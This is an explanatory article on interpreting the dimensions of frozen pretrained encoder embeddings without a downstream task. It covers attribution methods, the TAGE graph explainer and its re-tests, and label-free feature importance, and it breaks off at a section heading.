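# Explaining the dimensions of a pretrained encoder's embedding without a downstream task

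## What an embedding is and why a missing task makes it hard to explain

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained model, called an encoder, computes from one input, such as a sentence, a photograph, a molecule or a patch of land. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the number of dimensions depends on the encoder. Google's satellite-data encoder, AlphaEarth Foundations, outputs 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. The company's text encoders output 3,072 by default, according to Google's *Embeddings* guide. Inputs that are alike in ways that mattered during training tend to get similar lists, which makes the numbers useful to people who didn't build the encoder.

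Much of that use happens in two stages. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the industrial version, in which a team trains an encoder on a large mass of unlabelled data, freezes it so that its parameters no longer change, and then trains a small model, called a head, on the embeddings for each task. A task chosen after the encoder's training is called a downstream task. The head can be far smaller than the encoder. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) used a frozen image encoder with seven billion parameters, which outputs 4,096 numbers per image, and trained a head for the X-ray task with about 2.1 million parameters, roughly 0.03 per cent as many. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), Meta's report on that encoder, stresses that this saves computation, since a single pass through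 the frozen encoder can serve several tasks.

A company might run each customer message, such as "I was charged twice, thanks", through a frozen text encoder once and store the resulting 3,072 numbers. A routing head turns these numbers into a score for each department, and a fraud head turns them into a probability that the sender is an impostor. Search software embeds the query and returns the stored messages whose embeddings are at the smallest angle to the query's, which requires no head. To predict which customers will leave, the company can later train another head without changing the encoder. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) followed this routine with accident reports, encoding each factual statement once and then comparing three kinds of head on the result.

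Google, however, strongly recommends adding a short task instruction before the text when using its newest encoder, so the same message gets one embedding for search and another for classification. A company that embeds each message only once can reuse the embedding across tasks but may lose some accuracy.

### Attribution needs one number

Suppose the routing head sends the message to billing and a manager wants to know why. The usual answer is an attribution, which gives each part of the input (a word in a message or a pixel in an image) a score for how much it contributed to the output. That contribution is measured relative to a baseline, an input that stands for absence, such as an empty message or a black image.

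Suppose a toy model scores messages for billing. It starts at 0.5, adds 2 for "charged", 1 for "twice" and −0.5 for "thanks", and ignores other words. The message above scores 3.0 and an empty message scores 0.5. For a linear model, the natural attribution of an input part is its weight times its value, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes, so the three words get 2, 1 and −0.5. These add up to 2.5, the difference between the two scores. The attributions therefore satisfy completeness, which means they sum to the explained number minus its value at the baseline, here the empty message. Lundberg and Lee call essentially the same property "local accuracy" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced the popular method SHAP.

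A deep network has no fixed weights of this kind. Its gradient at the input is the nearest equivalent, and it can fail badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives the input no credit for an output that it raised from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

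attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, and completeness holds.

Completeness only requires the scores to add up to the right total, so two methods can satisfy it and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while a method from the economics of cost-sharing assigns ½ to each variable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and recommends reporting the assumptions along with the scores.

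Embeddings pose a more basic problem, because F in the formula above has a single output and an embedding has many. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) observe in *Attribution Through the Decoder* that each standard method explains one scalar target, which for a classifier is naturally the score of the predicted class. The Captum library has the same restriction. According to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation, the user has to pick an output with a "target" index unless the model returns only one number.

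Choosing which output to explain is easy with a classifier, because its outputs have names. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) imagine a prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask about either probability, or about the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. An encoder's outputs have no such names. Google's release page for the satellite embeddings describes dimension A00 as "The 0th axis of the embedding vector" and continues in the same way to A63. According to the page, the dimensions are "not independently interpretable". In payment fraud, older models output a risk score, whereas Visa's new kind of model outputs embeddings for other models to use, according to the company's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026).

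An analyst could attribute every dimension, but for the five-word message that makes 15,360 scores, each measuring one word's contribution to a number whose meaning nobody knows. There is also no neutral way to merge these scores. In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved that any attribution rule that mixes outputs violates at least one of the four classical Shapley axioms, which include completeness under the name efficiency.

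The alternative is to reduce the embedding to a single summary number and compute attributions for that number, but someone has to choose the summary. Bin Zaqy and Bent proved that every fixed smooth summary has at least two blind points on the sphere of possible outputs, where turning the vector slightly leaves the summary unchanged to first order. Both of the Google encoders above output vectors of length one by default, so the theorem applies to them, but it doesn't establish whether real inputs produce embeddings near a blind point.

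### Three meanings of "label"

Researchers often call explanation without a downstream task "label-free", which can be confusing because "label" can mean three things. A label can be the answer to a downstream task, such as the department that staff recorded for each message. It can also be a term people use to describe inputs, such as "urgent", "written in French" or "irrigated". Finally, it can be part of the signal that trained the encoder. Task-free explanation doesn't use the labels, head or definition of any downstream task, but it can use human descriptive terms and anything that went into the encoder's training.

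Pretrained encoders differ in how much their training relies on labels. Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 on images without annotation, while other image encoders learn from captions or from classes that people assigned. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) counts about 30,000 "labels" in the training of BERT, an early text encoder, but these are the possible values of a hidden piece of text. Google did use real labels for AlphaEarth, which it trained partly to reproduce a land-cover map of the United States. The version used to produce the public dataset also had a crop map as a target. An economist who uses AlphaEarth embeddings to study house prices still has a task that Google did not train the encoder for, but Google partly anticipated their use for mapping crops.

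Analysts usually bring in human vocabulary with a probe, a simple model, usually linear, that they fit to test whether embeddings carry some property in readable form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name for linear classifiers on a network's internal features. The prediction is g(Wh + b), where h is the embedding, the analyst fits W and b, and g turns the result into, say, a class. A linear head can have the same formula, but it is used to perform a task rather than to test the embedding. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes the annotated dataset an explicit part of the definition. An analyst who probes the customer messages for urgency therefore needs messages that somebody has marked as urgent or not, even if there is no downstream task.

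### Three things one might want explained

"Explain dimension 812" is also an ambiguous request. It may mean identifying which parts of the input drove this dimension on this message, which is an attribution with the dimension as its target. The answer might be that "charged" added 0.08 and "twice" added 0.05, raising the value from −0.02 at the baseline to 0.11. That answer is precise, but it doesn't explain what 0.11 means.

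Working out what a dimension stands for requires looking at its values across many inputs. An analyst can sort thousands of messages by their value on dimension 812 and look for what the top ones share, or compare the values with something already measured. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) took the second approach for farmland. Dimension A49 tracked average greenness as measured by the Sentinel-2 satellite (a rank correlation of 0.77), and A38 correlated negatively with a moisture index (−0.72). But A49 was also the best single match for one of the radar measurements. The full embedding captured one infrared band far better than any single dimension did. The best dimension reached a correlation of only 0.60, while a linear probe on the embedding explained 93 per cent of the variance in held-out data. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding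 Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar pattern across the continental United States, where single dimensions correlated with recognisable properties of the land and the full embedding reconstructed most of the 26 environmental variables tested.

We can't tell which dimensions a head uses without having the head. A linear head computes b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , so dimension j contributes wⱼhⱼ to the score. Such a weighted combination of dimensions is called a direction. The routing head may give dimension 812 a large weight and the fraud head may give it zero weight, even though the dimension's values, and whatever they represent, are the same for both heads. TAGE, the graph explainer of Xie and colleagues, separates identifying the dimensions a head uses from attributing dimensions to parts of the input.

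Confusing these questions leads to mistakes, most often with probes. A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the embedding, but not that any model relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats this point in its survey of current methods. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

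### Who cannot wait for the task

A team with one head and one task can skip most of this, because it can attribute the head's score through the encoder to the input words without explaining the embedding's 3,072 numbers.

Those who release encoders do not have that option, because other people build the heads. Google's *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding Dataset* offers the same 64 numbers for classification, regression, change detection and similarity search, without listing the maps that users will make. Makers of text encoders can offer mostly benchmark results instead. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) compared 25 current models in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, and they remark that evaluation has focused on downstream scores more than on why one model beats another. A high score gives little guidance to a user whose task is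 not in the benchmark.

Auditors have a similar problem. An auditor deciding whether the company may use its message encoder at all would want to know, for example, whether the embeddings encode a customer's native language. Waiting for the heads would mean approving the encoder before learning the answer.

Teams that run many heads want to avoid training a separate explainer for each one. Xie and colleagues say that one industrial encoder can have tens to hundreds of heads. They also give the example of ToxCast, a collection of chemical data with 167 prediction tasks, for which the learned explainers of the time would have needed 167 separate training runs. This argument is strong only for explainers that need training. Integrated Gradients needs none and can be applied to each of the 167 outputs in turn, although somebody still has to read the results.

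Researchers have taken four approaches. Some explain each dimension in advance and let each later task weight the explanations. Others explain the embedding as a whole. A third group replaces the dimensions with more readable units, now usually by using a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A fourth group argues for waiting until the task is known. They disagree about whether single dimensions mean anything on their own, whether an explanation made today covers a task that arrives next year, and how to check an explanation while the tasks are still unknown.

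## First view: explain each dimension and let each task weight the results

With some attribution methods, the attribution of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the attributions. An analyst can use such a method to attribute each dimension to the input parts in advance, store the scores, and later combine them using the weights of a new head. If the head is linear, the result is exactly the attribution the method would give for the head's score, even if the analyst didn't know the task when computing the stored scores.

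### One table for every linear head

Let aᵢ(F) be the attribution of input part i when F is the explained number. An attribution method is linear in the model if

aᵢ(αF + βG) = α·aᵢ(F) + β·aᵢ(G)

for any models F and G and any constants α and β. Integrated Gradients has this property, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and integrals behave the same way. The Shapley values behind SHAP have it too. In a linear head's score, s = b + w₁h₁ + … + w_d·h_d, the constant b doesn't depend on the input and gets no attribution, which leaves

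aᵢ(s) = w₁·aᵢ(h₁) + … + w_d·aᵢ(h_d).

Suppose a toy encoder with three dimensions outputs (2, −1, 0.5) for the message "late refund" and zeros for an empty message. The table below lists the attributions for each dimension and, in the last two columns, for two heads added later.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Head (1, 0, 2) | Head (0, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "late" | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| "refund" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
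| Total | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The head with weights (1, 0, 2) scores the message 3. "Late" contributes 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 0 = 1.5, and "refund" contributes 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. The head with weights (0, −1, 0) scores the message 1, all from "late". Neither calculation needs the encoder, and if the attributions are complete for each dimension, they are also complete for each head.

A search query can take the place of a head. If all embeddings have length one, the similarity between a query with embedding q and a stored message with embedding h is q₁h₁ + … + q_d·h_d, so the query's embedding serves as the weights. The analyst can then use the same table to find which words of the message made it similar to the query.

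All columns must share one baseline, and the scores must keep their signs, since contributions of +1 and −1 to a head's score should cancel. The dimensions don't have to mean anything, because rotating the embedding and adjusting the heads to match would leave every word's score for every head unchanged.

Making the table takes a lot of computation. In gradient-based attribution, one backward pass through the encoder yields the gradient of one number, so a table for 3,072 dimensions takes 3,072 times as many passes as explaining one head's score, and it covers only one message. A company with a hundred heads would save computation by attributing each head's score directly. The table is more useful when one party owns the encoder and another owns the head. The encoder's owner can compute the table before the head exists, and customers can apply their weights to it without running the encoder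 or revealing the head.

### Why a curved head breaks the sum

In a nonlinear head, the effect of one dimension depends on the dimensions' values. Suppose a head multiplies the first dimension by the third. For the message above, these are 2 and 0.5, so the score is 1. The gradient at this embedding is (0.5, 0, 2). Weighting each dimension's explanation by the gradient gives "late" 0.75 and "refund" 1.25, which add up to 2, twice the score.

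At each point of the line that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the input, the chain rule gives

∂D/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂D/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

for a head D. If the head is linear, ∂D/∂hⱼ is the constant wⱼ. It can move outside the integral, and what stays inside is the stored attribution for dimension j. In the multiplying head, ∂D/∂hⱼ changes along the line, from (0, 0, 0) at the baseline to (0.5, 0, 2) at the message, and no fixed set of weights will do for every message. An analyst who kept the embedding and its gradients at every step could still explain any differentiable head, but with fifty steps this means storing fifty tables instead of one.

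Many classifiers compute a linear score from the embedding and then convert it to a probability. The rule is exact for the score but not for the probability, and explaining the score is often enough. A head with a hidden layer usually has no score that is linear in the embedding.

### TAGE takes the head's weights as an input

Xie and colleagues built TAGE to handle heads with a hidden layer, but its explanations are approximate. TAGE explains graph neural networks, which encode data made of nodes and edges, such as the atoms and chemical bonds in a molecule. A head explainer computes how much each dimension matters to the head and outputs a list of weights called the condition vector. An embedding explainer, which is a small neural network, then uses the condition vector and the graph to compute an importance score for every edge.

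With a stored table, the analyst attributes the dimensions first and applies the weights afterwards, whereas TAGE needs the weights before it can score any edge. Unlike the table's attributions, TAGE's explanation for two dimensions together needn't equal the sum of their separate explanations, and its scores don't satisfy completeness.

Xie and colleagues train the embedding explainer before any downstream head exists, so they use random condition vectors as stand-ins for future heads. They decided against explaining the task that trained the encoder, such as reconstructing the graph, because later tasks may have little to do with it.

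1. Draw a condition vector p, with one entry per dimension, from a Laplace distribution centred on zero.
2. For each edge, feed the embeddings of the nodes at its two ends, together with p, into the embedding explainer, which returns a score.
3. Reduce the graph to its high-scoring edges and run this subgraph through the frozen encoder.
4. Multiply the embeddings of the graph and the subgraph by p, entry by entry, so that the emphasised dimensions count most.
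5. Adjust the embedding explainer so that each graph matches its own subgraph better than it matches the subgraphs of other graphs.

A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at its centre. With the scale of 0.2 used for molecules, about 63 per cent of the entries lie within 0.2 of zero and about 5 per cent lie beyond 0.6. The choice encodes a task prior, which is an assumption about which downstream tasks are likely. Here the assumption is that each head relies heavily on a few dimensions. Xie and colleagues support it with plots showing that the gradients of actual heads roughly follow a Laplace distribution.

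The comparison in the last step uses a contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs for being similar and mismatched pairs for being different. One of the two versions in the paper is InfoNCE:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(uᵢ · vⱼ) ]

Here N is the number of graphs in the batch, uᵢ is the embedding of graph i multiplied by p, and vⱼ is the embedding of graph j's subgraph, also multiplied by p. The loss falls when uᵢ · vᵢ grows relative to uᵢ · vⱼ for j ≠ i. Because both embeddings are multiplied by p, dimension k's contribution to each dot product is scaled by pₖ².

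The experiments on molecules and proteins used the other version, which is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The sign in the printed formula looks reversed, since minimising the formula would push each graph's embedding away from that of its own subgraph. In DIG, the software library that hosts TAGE, the general-purpose code for this loss has the opposite sign and brings matching pairs together, so a misprint is more likely than a mistake in the experiments.

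Neither loss alone would produce a useful explanation, because the best match for a graph is the whole graph. A size penalty, proportional to the sum of the edge scores, therefore adds to the total loss for every edge the explainer keeps. Another term is meant to control the entropy of the scores, which is higher the further they are from 0 or 1.

Once a head exists, the head explainer computes the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the embedding, normalises it and sets negative entries to zero, all without training. Xie and colleagues drop the negative entries to keep only positive influences on the prediction, but a dimension that supports the prediction can also have a negative gradient. In the toy example, the head (0, −1, 0) gets its whole score from a dimension with a value of −1 and a weight of −1. If normalising only rescales the gradient, the condition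 vector for this head is all zeros and leaves out the only dimension that contributed to the score. Embeddings without negative values don't have this problem.

A user without a head can ask about one dimension by entering a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that dimension and 0 everywhere else. Training includes few vectors like this, because at a scale of 0.2 a given entry has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of reaching an absolute value of 1, and the other entries are almost never all zero.

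### The fidelity results

The main baselines were two earlier explainers that learn from the predictions of a finished model. GNNExplainer optimises a new explanation for every graph or node. PGExplainer trains one network per task, which can explain new graphs without further optimisation. For M tasks and N inputs, GNNExplainer needs M × N optimisations and PGExplainer needs M, while TAGE needs one.

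Xie and colleagues used three groups of data, each with a frozen encoder and heads with one hidden layer. For molecules, they trained the encoder on two million unlabelled compounds and the heads on four datasets from the MoleculeNet benchmark. BACE records whether a compound inhibits an enzyme, HIV whether it inhibits the virus, BBBP whether it crosses the blood–brain barrier, and SIDER which side effects a drug has. The protein data record which proteins interact in 24 human tissues and include 121 yes-or-no questions about protein function. The fidelity comparison covers five of these questions. The third group is a private network from an online shop, with 5.86 million nodes and 63 million edges, where the heads are trained to detect fraudulent buyers, sellers and reviews.

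Fidelity here is the average drop in the probability of the explained class when the edges that the explainer marked as important are removed. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on average, the fidelity is 0.5. Removing more edges usually lowers the probability further, so comparisons let each explainer remove roughly the same amount of the graph.

| Task | PGExplainer trained on this task | Best PGExplainer trained on another task | TAGE |
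|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 0.252 ± 0.340 | 0.026 ± 0.022 | 0.378 ± 0.293 |
| HIV | 0.473 ± 0.404 | 0.013 ± 0.029 | 0.595 ± 0.321 |
| BBBP | 0.182 ± 0.169 | 0.001 ± 0.237 | 0.193 ± 0.161 |
| SIDER | 0.444 ± 0.391 | 0.012 ± 0.219 | 0.521 ± 0.278 |
| Protein task 0 | 0.184 ± 0.344 | 0.034 ± 0.310 | 0.271 ± 0.385 |
| Protein task 1 | 0.197 ± 0.380 | 0.046 ± 0.447 | 0.300 ± 0.415 |
| Protein task 2 | 0.345 ± 0.458 | 0.097 ± 0.320 | 0.499 ± 0.480 |
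| Protein task 3 | 0.262 ± 0.418 | 0.075 ± 0.364 | 0.289 ± 0.427 |
| Protein task 4 | 0.242 ± 0.373 | 0.223 ± 0.438 | 0.330 ± 0.442 |
| Shop: buyers | 0.201 ± 0.223 | 0.174 ± 0.446 | 0.271 ± 0.183 |
| Shop: sellers | 0.325 ± 0.403 | 0.547 ± 0.477 | 0.652 ± 0.343 |
| Shop: reviews | 0.231 ± 0.418 | 0.418 ± 0.368 | 0.569 ± 0.421 |

TAGE has the highest average in all twelve rows, although it was not trained on any of the tasks. On HIV it scores 0.595, against 0.473 for the PGExplainer trained on HIV and −0.001 for the one trained on BACE. A score around zero means that removing the bonds marked as important made no difference on average.

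The spreads are about as large as the averages. They appear to be standard deviations across individual molecules or nodes, in which case they don't make the averages very uncertain. Over a thousand molecules, a standard deviation of 0.34 implies a standard error of about 0.01. The spreads matter more to someone explaining a single molecule, for which the fidelity may well be near zero. They also don't include variation between training runs of the explainer, which Xie and colleagues did not report. That variation could easily erase the lead of 0.011 on BBBP or 0.027 on protein task 3.

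On the molecules, TAGE learned from the two million unlabelled compounds, while each PGExplainer had only its own collection. Xie and colleagues also trained a separate TAGE on each collection. It still beat PGExplainer on all four, with 0.541 on HIV and 0.402 on BACE, so the extra data don't explain the result. But part of the lead depends on how many bonds the explainers may remove. In a separate comparison on BACE, TAGE led PGExplainer by 0.335 to 0.252 at the strictest setting but only by 0.531 to 0.516 at the loosest. On HIV and protein task 2, TAGE did better only when few edges counted as important.

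Each head has two classes, such as "inhibits the virus" and "doesn't". For every method, Xie and colleagues kept only the higher of the two fidelity scores, because the learned baselines often explained only one class well. PGExplainer's fidelity for the positive class of SIDER, for example, was close to zero. Keeping the higher score inflates every number in the table, and the class behind the number may differ from one method to another. Chemists mostly want to know which part of a molecule gives it a property, and the table doesn't show how well TAGE identifies that part.

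Xie and colleagues also conclude that task-specific explainers fail to generalise. That holds for the molecules and for most of the protein tasks. On the shop data, however, the PGExplainer trained on buyers scored 0.547 on sellers, while the one trained on sellers scored only 0.325. On reviews, the buyers' explainer scored 0.418, compared with 0.231 for the one trained on reviews. Perhaps the three kinds of fraud leave similar traces, so an explanation for one suits the others. PGExplainer may also have trained badly on sellers and reviews, in which case TAGE's lead on these two tasks is partly due to a weak baseline.

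### Why a task-free explainer might win

TAGE outperformed PGExplainer, even though PGExplainer was built for the task and TAGE never encountered it. Xie and colleagues say one would expect the opposite, and they attribute the result to the fact that different embeddings can lead to the same prediction. For example, the toy head (1, 0, 2) gives a score of 3 to both (2, −1, 0.5) and (3, 7, 0). PGExplainer learns to find a subgraph that preserves the prediction, so it can succeed with a subgraph whose embedding is quite unlike the original. TAGE has to preserve the embedding on the emphasised dimensions, which is a stricter requirement and gives it more to learn from.

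This is plausible, but no experiment isolates it. TAGE's edge-scoring network closely follows PGExplainer's, and the test with equal data removes another difference between the two methods. But TAGE also uses a condition vector and trains on thousands of invented heads. Training PGExplainer's network to preserve the full embedding, without a condition vector, would have separated these influences.

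An explanation of a head's prediction doesn't need to preserve dimensions that the head ignores, so a stricter explanation isn't always better. TAGE relies on the condition vector to leave those dimensions out, which means it depends on a gradient taken at a single point of a nonlinear head.

### Time as a function of the number of tasks

Xie and colleagues timed the three learned explainers on the protein data with one graphics processor. In seconds, for T tasks, their measurements amount to

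TAGE: 1,405 + 583·T
PGExplainer: 7,117·T + 427·T
GNNExplainer: 20,040·T

TAGE trains only once, which takes 1,405 seconds. For one task, TAGE takes 1,988 seconds including training, and PGExplainer takes about 7,500, so TAGE is faster even when its training is used for only one task. For all 121 tasks, TAGE needs about 71,900 seconds, or 0.83 days, compared with an estimated 10.7 days for PGExplainer and 28 days for GNNExplainer.

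TAGE's speed-up over PGExplainer rises from about 3.8 for one task to almost 13 by 121 tasks, then levels off, because the one-off training time has become negligible and each further task takes TAGE 583 seconds against about 7,544 for PGExplainer. Once both explainers are trained, TAGE is slower, at 583 seconds per task against 427, so its savings come entirely from training. The fidelity plots include two methods that need no training, GradCAM and DeepLIFT, but Xie and colleagues claim an advantage only over the learned explainers.

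### Explaining one dimension without any head

All of the fidelity scores come from heads. This view is meant to explain single dimensions in advance, but the evidence for those explanations is only pictures. Xie and colleagues show several molecules with the top tenth of their bonds in red, first for a head and then for two dimensions with relatively high values. Different dimensions highlight different parts of the molecule, and the red bonds tend to form connected pieces.

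Chemical literature supports some of the pictures. For BACE, TAGE highlighted a ring structure that also occurs in a series of known inhibitors, while the baselines marked groups that an inhibitor doesn't need. But this evidence concerns the explanations for the BACE head, not those for single dimensions. The fidelity scores printed under the single-dimension pictures measure the change in the BACE prediction and are included only for reference.

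An easy, direct test would be to remove the bonds that TAGE marks for a dimension, run the molecule through the encoder again, and compare the change in that dimension with the change from removing random bonds. Even a good result would only show which bonds the dimension depends on in one molecule, not what the dimension represents.

Other researchers have tried to explain dimensions across a whole graph, and *TACENR* (Papanikou and Pitoura, 2026) describes two of their methods. DINE explains each dimension by the edges it helps to reconstruct. The other method compares each dimension's values with known properties of the nodes, such as the number of neighbours. Both reveal more than TAGE does about what a dimension represents, but neither shows how the encoder computed the dimension's value for a particular node.

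### Re-tests by other groups

Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, tested the published TAGE code alongside other explainers on graph classification. They trained each explainer several times with different random seeds and compared the top ten edges from each run using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. TAGE scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on Mutagenicity, a large collection of molecules. On the much smaller Mutag collection, one pair of runs scored only 0.36, or about five shared edges out of ten. PGExplainer was no more stable overall than TAGE, which had the higher index in 10 of the 18 comparisons. RCExplainer, a task-specific method, was usually more stable than both.

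TAGE did worse when Kosan and colleagues added random edges to the graphs, where its explanations changed more than those of PGExplainer and RCExplainer. They attribute this to TAGE's reliance on gradients alone. That is doubtful, because only its head explainer uses gradients directly, and its embedding explainer is a trained network. Their recommendations also differ from the TAGE paper's ranking. They found no method that was best on all datasets and preferred RCExplainer or GNNExplainer. Both rankings can be correct, because Kosan and colleagues measured how often the explanation subgraph alone leads to the same prediction as the full graph, whereas the TAGE paper's fidelity metric measures the damage from removing that subgraph.

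None of this tested TAGE without a task, but Kang, Han and Park (2024) did in *UNR-Explainer*, using encoders that compute an embedding for each node of a network. They removed the edges that each method identified as important and checked whether the node's nearest neighbours in the embedding space changed. On Cora, a network of scientific papers and their citations, removing TAGE's edges replaced all the nearest neighbours for 23 per cent of the nodes. Removing the edges found by their own method did so for 91 per cent, but that method, unlike TAGE, searches specifically for edges that have this effect.

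The comparison with random walks is more damaging, because a random walk doesn't optimise anything. Edges from a walk that started at the node replaced all the neighbours for 27 per cent of the nodes on Cora, with fewer edges than TAGE needed. On PubMed, another citation network, the walk did this for 48 per cent of the nodes with 2 edges on average, while TAGE did it for 8 per cent with almost 12. The test favours edges close to the node, since these encoders build an embedding largely from a node's immediate surroundings. Still, an explainer meant to find what shaped an embedding should find those edges too.

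The two groups also got very different results with TAGE on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with small house-shaped structures that a correct explanation should pick out. Xie and colleagues explained a classifier and reported an almost perfect ranking of the edges (area under the curve 0.999), though some versions of PGExplainer match it. Kang and colleagues explained an encoder trained without labels and found that only 42 per cent of what TAGE selected belonged to the houses, compared with 89 per cent for a random walk. The encoders and measures differ, so the gap has no single cause. The second experiment also had no head to supply a condition vector, and TAGE has no rule for choosing one.

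Papanikou and Pitoura propose such a rule for their own method, which describes a node by the properties that make its embedding similar to some embeddings and different from others. If there is a head, they weight the dimensions by its gradient with negative entries set to zero, much as TAGE does. Otherwise, they weight each dimension by its variance across all nodes. On Cora, weighting by the head's gradient reduced the squared error of their explanations by about 9 per cent for two types of encoder and 25 per cent for a third. With variance weights and encoders trained without labels, the reductions were 10, 3 and 1 per cent for the same three types, and only the 10 per cent reduction was statistically significant. Variance appears to be a poor substitute for the head's gradient, although differences between the encoders may explain part of the gap.

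They did not compare their method with TAGE, which they class as an explainer of single dimensions, and they argue that it is better to explain the representation as a whole. Hajiramezanali et al. (2024), in *Score-Based Explainability for Graph Representations*, had already adapted existing graph explainers to find the connected subgraph most responsible for the entire embedding.

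## Second view: explain the whole embedding, not its dimensions

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object to explaining single dimensions because they "lack semantic meaning". Developers could train encoders to have meaningful dimensions, but Lin and colleagues point out that this requires either concept labels for every training example or changes to the training that may be undesirable. It also doesn't help with an existing encoder. They prefer to explain how similar the embedding is to other embeddings. Similarity depends on all the dimensions, and because it is one number, the usual attribution methods work on it.

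A similarity needs something to compare with. Some methods compare the input with itself, and others use examples that the analyst picks.

### Similarity to the input's own embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar compare the input with itself. Let f be the encoder and x the input. They hold the embedding f(x) fixed and define, for any other input x̃, the inner product

g(x̃) = f₁(x)·f₁(x̃) + … + f_d(x)·f_d(x̃).

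The analyst then attributes g at the point x̃ = x, using any attribution method that is linear in the model. In code, this takes only a small wrapper around the encoder. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result label-free feature importance. By linearity, the score of input part i is

bᵢ = f₁(x)·aᵢ(f₁) + … + f_d(x)·aᵢ(f_d),

which is the rule for reusing stored attributions, with the embedding's own values as the weights. The toy message "late refund" has the embedding (2, −1, 0.5). "Late" has attributions of 1.5, −1 and 0 for the three dimensions, so it gets 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 4. "Refund", with 0.5, 0 and 0.5, gets 1.25. For a 3,072-dimensional encoder, this takes one attribution instead of 3,072.

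If the underlying method satisfies completeness, the scores add up to the squared length of the embedding minus a baseline value. In the example, the baseline value is zero, and the scores 4 and 1.25 add up to 5.25, which is 2² + (−1)² + 0.5². With Integrated Gradients, the baseline value is the inner product of the input's embedding with the embedding of the baseline input. If embeddings have length one, as Google's do by default, and the baseline input is an empty message, the scores add up to one minus the cosine similarity between the message and the empty message.

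*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) examines encoders that turn geographical coordinates into embeddings. The technique it uses needs a "null" embedding to estimate noise, but coordinates have no natural empty version because every coordinate is a real place. The paper instead uses the north pole, which most training datasets cover sparsely or not at all.

Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by neuron activity. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so it gets no weight, and a more active neuron gets more weight. This makes sense for encoders whose outputs are never negative. In other encoders, zero may be an ordinary value, and a dimension that is large for every input would dominate the scores without distinguishing between inputs.

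Rotating the embedding doesn't change the scores, because rotation preserves inner products, so analysts don't have to treat the encoder's axes as special. But stretching an axis does change the scores. If the toy encoder output its third dimension in units ten times smaller, the embedding would be (2, −1, 5). A linear head could compensate by dividing its third weight by ten, and its predictions and their explanations would stay the same. But the label-free score of "refund" would rise from 1.25 to 26, while that of "late" would stay at 4.

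*MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) explains the two-dimensional maps that biologists draw of cells. It trains a neural network to reproduce the map, attributes each coordinate to the genes separately, and adds each gene's absolute scores. This total depends on the choice of axes. For example, a gene with scores of 1 and 0 for the two coordinates has a total of 1. If the map is rotated by 45 degrees, the gene's scores become about 0.71 and 0.71 in absolute value and its total becomes 1.41, although the distances between cells are unchanged.

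### Explaining an embedding by training examples

Crabbé and van der Schaar also score training examples by how much they matter to an embedding. One family of methods estimates how a model's error on an input would change if the model had trained without a given example. This is awkward for an autoencoder because its error depends on both the encoder, which compresses the input, and the decoder, which rebuilds it, but users usually keep only the encoder. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore count only the effect that passes through the encoder's parameters. They found no obvious way to extend this to contrastive training, where each error involves several inputs.

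The other family of methods needs only embeddings. The simplest, nearest neighbours, scores each training example by how close its embedding is to the input's. Another, SimplEx, approximates the input's embedding with a weighted average of training embeddings and uses the weights as scores. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change either method's scores. A manager can understand the output without knowing anything about dimensions, by reading the three earlier messages that most resemble a new one. A company that lacks the encoder's training data could use its own stored messages, but the scores would then show only which messages resemble the input, not which ones influenced the encoder.

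### How the scores behave on three encoders

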